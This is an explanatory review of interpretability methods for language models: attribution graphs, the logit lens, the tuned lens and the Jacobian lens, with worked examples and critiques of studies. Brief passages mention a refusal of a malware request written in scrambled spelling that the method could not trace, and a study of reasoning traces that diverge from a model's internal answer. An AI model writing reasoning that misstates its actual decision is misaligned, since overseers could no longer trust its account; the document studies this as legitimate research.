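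with trained matrices D. Training penalises both the gap between m_l and the real MLP output and the amount of feature activity. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024, the figures were 30 million and 235.

The next steps apply to one prompt at a time. The researchers add an error term wherever the reconstruction misses the real MLP output, which makes the substitute's output on this prompt identical to the model's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scales by which the normalisations divide. The only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to each feature is a plain sum:

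input to feature t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)

The sum runs over all earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The weight w_(s→t) covers every path from s to t through attention heads and residual connections. Although the number of paths is very large, one backward pass per target feature computes all its incoming weights.

Each product a_s · w_(s→t) becomes an arrow in a graph. If a "Texas" feature received 5 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −2 from an error term, its input would be 4 (these numbers are invented). Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, then

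B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, typically about a tenth of the total, and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then labels the surviving features, groups similar ones by hand and tests the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

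Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completes with "Austin". A model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contains both routes:

- Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
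- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming some capital.
- These two groups together raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that particular word.
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" to the features that promote "Austin", without Texas in between.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model output something other than a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it output "Sacramento".

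Some of these checks could hardly have failed. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, the interventions freeze the attention patterns and overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. The effect predicted by a direct arrow in the graph then nearly always appears in the test, because both come from the same fixed weights, so the weakening of the Texas features is weak evidence. The changed answers are much better evidence because they depend on how the rest of the real model responds.

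The size of the effects is harder to interpret. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also tended to try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these larger changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step about Texas, but they don't measure what share of the answer depends on it.

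### How much the graphs capture

The substitute matches the model perfectly once it has error terms, so more informative tests leave them out or measure how much they contribute. When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs without error terms, the top token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

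Two scores measure how completely a graph explains the model's computation. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly explained. One representative graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same prompt gave 0.37 and 0.78.

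A third kind of test compares the graph's predictions with what happens in the model. Over 20 prompts, how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when the first was ablated. When the researchers disturbed both the substitute and the real model, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than short ones.

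Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. That is a respectable rate for a new research tool, but readers who have seen only the published graphs will overestimate how well the method works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

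### What error terms and frozen attention hide

An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text poorly because it saw little of it in training. If so, the method is weakest on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

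Frozen attention causes a different failure. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but it omits the key step, in which the model matched the two "Aunts" to determine where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affected the output by directing attention.

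Attention scores can in principle be explained in terms of features. The score between two positions is a product of their states, so if each state is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from each position. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and added its results to attribution graphs.

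The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, this may be because something switched off the declining features, which a graph of active features won't include.

Cross-layer features can also hide what happens at each layer, because a single feature can write to many layers at once and so merge a long chain into one step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with one transcoder per layer had a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the real model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers.

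### Finding out what a feature does

Several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. The graphs have become easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what their features mean. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), Birardi and Paulo noted that even graphs for short prompts contain thousands of nodes, and that automatic labels are often based on the texts that activate a feature, without any causal test.

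*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used additional prompts to probe what features do in Gemma-2-2B, including the Dallas question and its Oakland counterpart. When one entity replaced another, 64% of early-layer features carried over, at an average depth of layer 6.3. Features that promote a particular output word sat at layer 16.4 on average and were more specific to the prompt. This fits the Dallas graph, where the word "Austin" comes at the end of the chain, although the tests covered only a handful of short prompts.

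In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) derive a feature's meaning from the model's weights and its behaviour on sample text. They mainly study sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream. Each feature has a key vector, whose dot product with the state determines how active the feature is, and a value vector v, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons, gives only the feature's direct effect on the token scores. For features in early layers, the top tokens are often unrelated word fragments.

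Query Lens includes what later layers do with v. Let G_1, …, G_K be the Jacobians of the attention and MLP parts that come after the feature, in order. The token scores are

s = W_U (I + G_K) … (I + G_2)(I + G_1) v

This formula has the same form as the two-layer expansion. Choosing I from every bracket gives the direct effect, and every other choice gives a path through one or more later components. Unlike an attribution graph, the formula doesn't freeze attention, so it also includes small changes in where the heads attend. A second version runs from the key vector back to the embeddings and ranks the input tokens that would most increase the feature's activation.

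Lee and colleagues tested both versions by comparing each method's top 25 tokens with the model's behaviour. For outputs, they forced a feature on and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. For inputs, they collected the tokens on which the feature was most active in real sentences. The table gives the percentage of these tokens that appeared in each method's top 25.

| Model | Outputs, direct effect only | Outputs, Query Lens | Inputs, direct effect only | Inputs, Query Lens |
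|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 21.7 |

The improvement is large on the input side but modest on the output side, where the confidence intervals overlap for the two larger models and even Query Lens misses about 85% to 91% of the tokens that a feature promotes. This may be partly because the test sets the feature to fixed strengths, possibly too far from its normal activation for a Jacobian to predict the effect well. Query Lens improves most on the direct reading when many layers lie between the feature and the end of the model being read, as one would expect if indirect effects accumulate.

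Lee and colleagues also ask whether each later layer reads only a small part of a feature's vector. For each of the 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a rank-64 map from features at the earlier layer to the later layer's response. Maps into the same later layer overlapped strongly, whichever layer the features came from, and maps into different layers overlapped much less. They conclude that each layer reads through its own subspace, but their overlap measure compares the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses. The result therefore supports the claim that each layer writes into a characteristic subspace. Testing what a layer reads would require comparing the row spaces.

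## Reading an intermediate state as a prediction: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to read an intermediate state is to treat it as the final one and apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it. This is possible because every state has as many coordinates as the final state, h_L. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called it the logit lens. Unlike an attribution graph, it needs no trained substitute for the MLPs.

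### The calculation

Run the model on a prompt, save the state h_l at some position, and compute

q_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the model produces the states for all layers and positions, and researchers usually display the predictions as a grid with the top token in each cell.

The final state equals h_l plus all the later updates, so q_l is the prediction the model would make if those updates were all zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the logit lens this way.

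The Paris and London model has three successive states:

| State | Vector | Root mean square | Paris minus London, after scaling | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 80% |
| After attention | (1, 2) | 1.58 | −0.63 | 35% |
| After the MLP | (4, 1) | 2.92 | 1.03 | 74% |

The prediction changes from "Paris" to "London" and back. For any model, the last row is necessarily the model's real output.

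These readings differ from the running total of a direct logit attribution, which divides every update by the final state's root mean square. That total would go from 0.34 to −0.34 to 1.03, giving "Paris" 58%, 42% and 74%. The logit lens divides each state by its own root mean square, which moves the two early probabilities further from 50%. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change their order.

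Barez et al. and *LLM Microscope* (2025) write the formula without the normalisation. If W_U already includes RMSNorm's learned constants, omitting the normalisation changes the probabilities but not the ranking of tokens. The probability in the last row of the table would become 95%.

### What the readings looked like in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers, as it processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave guesses of a suitable kind, such as the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". In most cases the model's eventual first choice already ranked near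 the top by the middle layers.

The readings converge on the model's output, which can be wrong. After "model with 175", the earlier readings included "million" and the final one was a comma, but the next word in the abstract is "billion".

The lens almost never gave the input token. By KL divergence, the reading after the first layer already resembled the final output more than the input, and nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model immediately converts its input into something else. Readers of the post pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, so the plot could mislead. In a second measurement, the input token's rank fell quickly, but often only into the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so some trace of the input remained.

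Another text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept a record of it somewhere, and at the first "plasma" the word did keep an unusually high rank through the layers. Each reading covers one position, so it can miss information that will determine the answer but that an attention head has not yet moved there from another position.

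### Why a middle state means anything when unembedded

The next-token loss doesn't require h_20 to give a sensible prediction when multiplied by W_U. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vectors differently at each layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would give nonsense. In the Paris and London model, rotating the final state (4, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 4). A later layer could rotate it back, but the lens would give "Paris" a probability of 15%.

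The post gives two reasons why real models don't do this. A layer adds to its input, so it can easily keep a vector in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are plausible, but the post doesn't test them.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues fits this account. They deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, and only deleting the first did serious damage. Zeroing one layer's update is therefore usually harmless, but the logit lens zeroes all the remaining updates at once, which matters a great deal in some models.

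### Models on which the logit lens fails

In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, so the lens mostly repeats the text. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text, even with a version of the lens that nostalgebraist had devised to help with this family of models. That version runs the last layer on h_l before unembedding the result.

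Tied embeddings, where a model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, may help explain the repeated input tokens. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, give this explanation for the same pattern in the early layers of Mamba, a model without attention. With tied embeddings, a token's initial vector tends to produce a high logit for that same token, and the pattern lasts until later layers change the vector enough. But GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, and its early layers rarely show the input, so tying can't be the full explanation.

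### Bias, and why the readings are not a series of beliefs

Even where the readings look sensible, the logit lens can systematically favour some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, once for the final output and once for the lens at layer l. If p̄ and q̄_l are these averages, then

bias_l = KL(p̄ ‖ q̄_l) = Σ_v p̄(v) · log₂(p̄(v) / q̄_l(v))

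For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times (2⁴ to 2⁵) less probability than the model's final output did, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own probabilities. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to that of Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005. These two models differ much less in how common each token is than GPT-Neo's middle layers, read through the lens, differ from its final output, even though one Pythia model is 75 times the size of the other.

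The bias means that the sequence q_1, q_2, …, q_L cannot be read as a rational forecaster's beliefs changing as evidence comes in. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 0.2%, while the final output gives it 4%. Anyone who knows these averages can predict, before seeing any text, that the probability of "the" will probably rise. A rational forecaster would have raised it already, because a forecast should equal the expected value of one's own later forecast. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the direction of the bias could make money on average by betting on the tokens to which the lens gives too little probability, without knowing anything about the text.

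This affects how to interpret a graph of one token's probability across layers. If the probability of "the" rises from layer 10 to layer 20, the layers in between may have added evidence for it, or the lens may distort less at layer 20. Comparing two prompts at the same layer is safer, because much of the distortion is common to both.

A lens with low bias can still be a poor one. For example, a lens that gave the average frequencies p̄ for every text would have no bias.

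### Drift and outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to several differences between intermediate and final states. For example, if the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero, every intermediate state lacks a component that W_U normally receives. This component may be much the same for every text, and so carry no information about the text, but leaving it out still shifts all the readings.

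Transformer states also often have a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions are unevenly spread over the layers. During normalisation, one large coordinate can shrink all the others. If the Paris and London model had a third coordinate that W_U ignores, the state (4, 1, 0) would yield 78% for "Paris", but (4, 1, 30) would yield 54%, although both contain the same evidence about the two cities. If a middle layer writes the 30 and the last layer removes it, the logit lens will show near-total uncertainty between those layers.

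To compare states across layers, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix at each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the matrices from then on. With those two removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew, which they call representational drift. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, whose format W_U fits.

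*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the problem as a rotated coordinate frame, much like the thought experiment in nostalgebraist's post. In the paper's results, decoding the middle layers with the model's own unembedding gave an accuracy of only 0.05 to 0.08. A learned linear map raised it to 0.30 to 0.36, so much of what the logit lens missed was available in different coordinates.

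### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects these faults in two steps. Belrose and colleagues first replace the zero that the logit lens puts in place of the remaining updates with a learned constant vector b_l:

LogitLens(h_l + b_l)

If the toy model's MLP added (3, −1) on every prompt, the right constant for the state after attention would be (3, −1). Adding it would raise the reading there from 35% to 74% "Paris", matching the output exactly.

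A constant can't undo a rotation or shrink an outlier dimension, so the second step adds a learned matrix A_l:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which Belrose and colleagues together call a translator. The language model, including its unembedding matrix W_U, stays frozen. For the largest GPT-2, each translator's matrix has 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while a new unembedding matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took considerably longer and often gave worse perplexity.

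The training loss is the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction:

loss_l = average of KL(p_final ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l))

This is distillation, in which one predictor learns to imitate another's whole distribution. The actual next token doesn't appear in the loss.

Training starts with every A_l equal to the identity and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. It uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.0, and a small weight penalty. Where possible, the text comes from the model's own pretraining validation data, with a separate part kept for testing. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

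### How well it predicts the output

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families. It had consistently much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and much lower bias. Its perplexity tended to fall smoothly with depth. The tuned lens also gave sensible predictions on the GPT-Neo-2.7B text where the logit lens gave nothing readable before layer 21.

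A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers too, with a modest rise in loss. In Pythia 12B, the rise was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and added loss), which supports the explanation by drift. Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them also raised the loss more than the reverse.

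Translators trained on a model also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna. On conversations between people and an assistant, the two sets of translators did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning of this kind apparently changes the format of the intermediate states very little.

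### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A lens could imitate the model's output well and still rely on features that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues devised causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions in h_l that most influence the lens's output and then removes them from the model as it runs.

To erase a direction v, they replace each state's component along v with the average of that component over a dataset. (Setting it to zero could do damage even if the component never varied, since the lens or the model might rely on it as a constant.) The influence of v on a function f is the average change in f's output:

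σ(v; f) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

They search for the direction that most influences the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erase each direction from the model's own states at that layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is more informative than the correlation, some of which was to be expected because a direction along which the states vary a lot will affect almost any function of them. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least important directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

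The same group also tested whether changing an intermediate state affects the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text chosen at random. They then compared the changes in log-probability in the two predictions, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

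### When the lens works out the answer itself

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its trained map can output the eventual answer before the model has computed it. The choice of training target only partly addresses this objection.

Distillation trains the translators to match the model's own prediction, so they gain nothing by being right where the model is wrong. If they were trained on the actual next token, they could learn to predict text better than the model does. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the states of Gemma-2-2B before unembedding, with the correct answers as the target. The network reached 100% accuracy on geography prompts, where the model itself gets 60%, and 95% on sequences such as the days of the week, where the model gets 78%. On sequences, its accuracy was above 90% by layer 5, while the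 logit lens found nothing until layer 18. Billa concludes that the answers are present early in a nonlinear form. That may be right, but the network may also have learned some of the answers from its training prompts.

Distillation rewards a translator for anticipating the later layers. If the map could be any function of h_l, the loss would be lowest when the lens gave the average of the final predictions over all inputs that lead to that state, which is the best possible forecast of the output. Suppose an early state at the end of the Colosseum prompt shows only that the name of a city comes next. The best forecast then favours cities that texts mention often, so the lens might rank "London" first even though the model never computed it. A causal test won't catch this, because the model also uses the direction that means "a city comes next".

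In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found this behaviour in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars and then name its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared in only some layers, and lower in the list of predictions.

In roughly the first third of the network, they found that the translators' matrices were close to the identity. When they removed b_l, the tuned lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's, which are mostly noise at that depth. Nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens there therefore comes from b_l, a constant that is the same for every prompt. The toy model's correction from 35% to 74% also comes from such a constant. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input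 in these layers, which is slightly too strong because h_l still enters the sum.

A control in the original tuned lens study gives similar evidence. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to turn directions from the weights of a small Pythia model into lists of tokens, and scored each list's coherence by how similar its tokens were in meaning. For one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.075 on the real weights and 0.070 on randomly shuffled ones, while the tuned lens scored 0.124 and 0.116. The tuned lens separated real weights from shuffled ones a little better, but its lists for shuffled weights scored higher than the logit lens's lists for real ones. A coherent list of tokens from a tuned lens is therefore weak evidence by itself.

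The tuned lens is the right tool for finding out how early the model's output can be predicted from its intermediate states, but it can be badly misleading when used to find out what the model has computed so far. Gurnee and colleagues prefer the Jacobian lens for that purpose, and they still find the logit lens very useful in the later layers.

### How researchers use the lenses now

The logit lens's fixed readout is an advantage when the aim is to change the output. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a state to make an answer more likely. Billa built such vectors by subtracting the average state on other prompts from the average state on prompts with the target answer. Billa chose to steer at the layer where a lens most often ranked the correct answer first. The table shows the effect of steering at that layer on Gemma-2-2B, as a share of the best achievable effect.

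| Type of prompt | Layer chosen with the logit lens | Layer chosen with the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

Billa's explanation is that the model decodes an added vector with its own unembedding, as the logit lens does, and not with a translator. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the analogy vectors come from only three target prompts and the word-transformation vectors from only four. In a larger test of 24 pairs of answers on five models, the logit lens's best accuracy on a pair had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. Part of this correlation comes from pairs where both accuracy and steering success were close to zero. Without those pairs, it was about 0.5 on two smaller models and at least 0.84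 on the larger ones.

Other studies use the logit lens to find where an answer appears or disappears. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) follows the probability of a word that the prompt forbids, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the point where a model loses a correct count of the letters in a word. Both lenses rank single tokens, so names that span several tokens need a workaround. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, represents each name by the first token of each of its main words and discards tokens that two candidates share.

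*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to find when a model settles on an answer during written reasoning. The paper checks the lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an intermediate state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The two methods agreed on about 75% of 8,864 reasoning steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not, so the paper calls the lens conservative. That is fair for counting settled answers, provided that Patchscopes is right in the disputed cases and the model doesn't work out the answer during the second prompt. But if the aim is to show that the written reasoning and the internal answer differ, missed answers make the mismatch look bigger than it is.

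Researchers often use the tuned lens to check logit-lens results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated its logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found little difference, though it trained each lens only once. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses the tuned lens to test whether wrong answers settle in later layers. They did in nearly every comparison, but most of the correlations were below 0.3.

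*What do your logits know?* applies the original training recipe to models that answer questions about images. The translators' training and the tests of their fit used only text, so it is unclear how well they predict the output when the prompt contains an image.

The logit lens's reading at the last layer must equal the model's output, so comparing the two catches some mistakes in using the lens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirms that they match for every prompt. Billa reports that accuracy collapses at the last layer of several models, down to 0.002 on geography prompts in one Qwen model, and attributes this to a mismatch in the normalisation. But by definition there can be no mismatch at that layer. The most likely cause is that the software had already normalised the last state and the lens normalised it again. The results for earlier layers may well be unaffected.

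### Which architectures the lenses suit

Both lenses rely on layers that only add to the residual stream. In the original 2017 transformer, each layer also normalised the stream after adding to it. The final state of such a model is not a plain sum of updates, so setting the later updates to zero doesn't have the same meaning. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their tests for this reason, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether either lens makes sense for such models. Few recent models have this design.

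Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, which don't use attention, and found the same pattern as in transformers. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

DeepSeek-V4 has several residual streams, and its later mixing matrices act on them even if the later layers' outputs are all zero. An analyst can either apply those matrices before unembedding an intermediate state or skip them, and the two methods may give different readings. They are equivalent in a plain transformer, which has no such matrices. The choice probably matters most in the early layers, where Zhao and colleagues found most of the mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For Kimi K3, an analyst would first have to decide which of its mixtures of earlier outputs to treat as the state.

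## The Jacobian lens: reading what a state disposes the model to say later

The Jacobian lens measures how the later layers respond, on average over many texts, to a small change in the state. The logit lens leaves out those layers, and the tuned lens learns to predict their result. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

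For each layer l, they compute the matrix

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t)

The average runs over a collection of texts, over the positions t in each text, and over every position t' from t onwards. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then continue as with the logit lens:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Such a state tends to make the model more likely to produce the tokens near the top of the resulting list, either immediately or later in the text.

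### What the matrix adds to the logit lens

The final state at position t is h_(l,t) plus all the later updates, so its derivative is

∂h_(L,t) / ∂h_(l,t) = I + ∂u_(l+1,t) / ∂h_(l,t) + … + ∂u_(L,t) / ∂h_(l,t)

The identity I comes from the residual stream, and the other terms are the responses of the later layers. If J_l were equal to I, the readout would be softmax(W_U · norm(h_l)), which is the logit lens. The identity term is missing for a later position t' because h_(l,t) can affect that position only through attention.

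In the Paris and London model, a later layer rotates the state (−1, 4) back into (4, 1). The logit lens ignores this rotation and gives "Paris" only 15%. The Jacobian lens corrects for it by first multiplying the state by J_l, which here is the same rotation, so it gives "Paris" 74%, matching the model's output.

If the last MLP instead adds (3, −1) on every prompt, the tuned lens learns that constant and gives "Paris" 74% from the state (1, 2). The derivative of a constant is zero, so J_l is I and the Jacobian lens gives 35%, the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens omits whatever the later layers add regardless of the state, which makes it worse at predicting the output but better at showing what this state contributes.

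### Computing the matrix

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text resembling the model's pretraining data. For each sequence, they ran the model once and stored its states. They then took one coordinate of the final state, set its gradient to 1 at all 128 positions, and ran backpropagation, the procedure used in training to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This gives the derivative of that coordinate, summed over positions, with respect to every stored state. For a state at position t, the sum includes only contributions from t onward, because causal masking prevents a state from affecting earlier positions. Averaging the derivatives over t gives one row of each layer's matrix.

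One backward pass per coordinate completes the matrices for that sequence, and the last step is to average them over all the sequences. Summing over t' instead of averaging makes every entry too large by the same factor, 64.5 for 128 tokens, but the final normalisation removes this factor. For a model with states of 4,096 numbers, computing the averaged matrices takes about 4.1 million backward passes in total. Afterwards, reading a state takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

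In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens built from only ten sequences beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it modestly. The default lens for that model leaves out the last layer because including it sometimes made the readings noisier.

### Why the average covers many texts

A Jacobian from a single text mixes up what a state generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses it in that text. Suppose that a small push along the direction for "Mars" raises the score of "Mars" by 1 in each of four texts. It also raises "red" by 2 in the first, "rover" by 2 in the second, "war" by 2 in the third and "chocolate" by 2 in the fourth. "Mars" is not the token that rises most in any of the texts, but on average it rises by 1 and each of the others by only 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

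Averaging also loses a great deal, as Wang and Reid (2026) show for Qwen3.6-27B in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They measured the size of the averaged matrix on a scale where the identity scores 1. For a state 39 layers before its target, the score was 0.46, and the readout's top token matched the model's top token only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the same matrix still carried "Italy" to the target. Most directions have effects that vary from text to text and cancel out in the average, leaving the few whose effects are consistent.

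According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens favours directions whose effect grows across layers and stays similar from one position to the next and across contexts. A document's topic, for example, persists across positions, while the part of speech changes rapidly. The lens should therefore show topics more readily than parts of speech, even if the model represents both.

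### Why later positions count

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why the lens includes later positions. At "Jordan", the model retrieves many facts about the man, including basketball, before the prompt indicates which one will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token there but likely to appear a few tokens later, so a derivative that counts only the current position would mostly miss this.

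The experiments fit this explanation. In Nanda's reading of the comparisons between versions of the method, a Jacobian lens restricted to a single target position recovers known concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the advantage comes from later positions. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that even the restricted version gives visibly better readings in earlier layers. The scores may not reflect this because a lens gets full credit for finding the concept at any layer.

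The later outputs that a state affects are often close to it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs join a position to itself or to a near neighbour. The rest involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions improved its recovery of intermediate concepts, presumably because the other positions add mostly noise. The paper also tried to separate near-term predictions from longer-lasting concepts by keeping or removing the same-position Jacobians, but the lens's recovery of both improved or worsened together.

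### Why a derivative and not a regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but their readings differ greatly. Nanda argues that a regression, as in the tuned lens, finds what usually accompanies a concept by the end of the network. If the state contains "basketball", the best guess about the final state also includes whatever the model tends to compute from "basketball". The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of the concept, too little to trigger that further processing.

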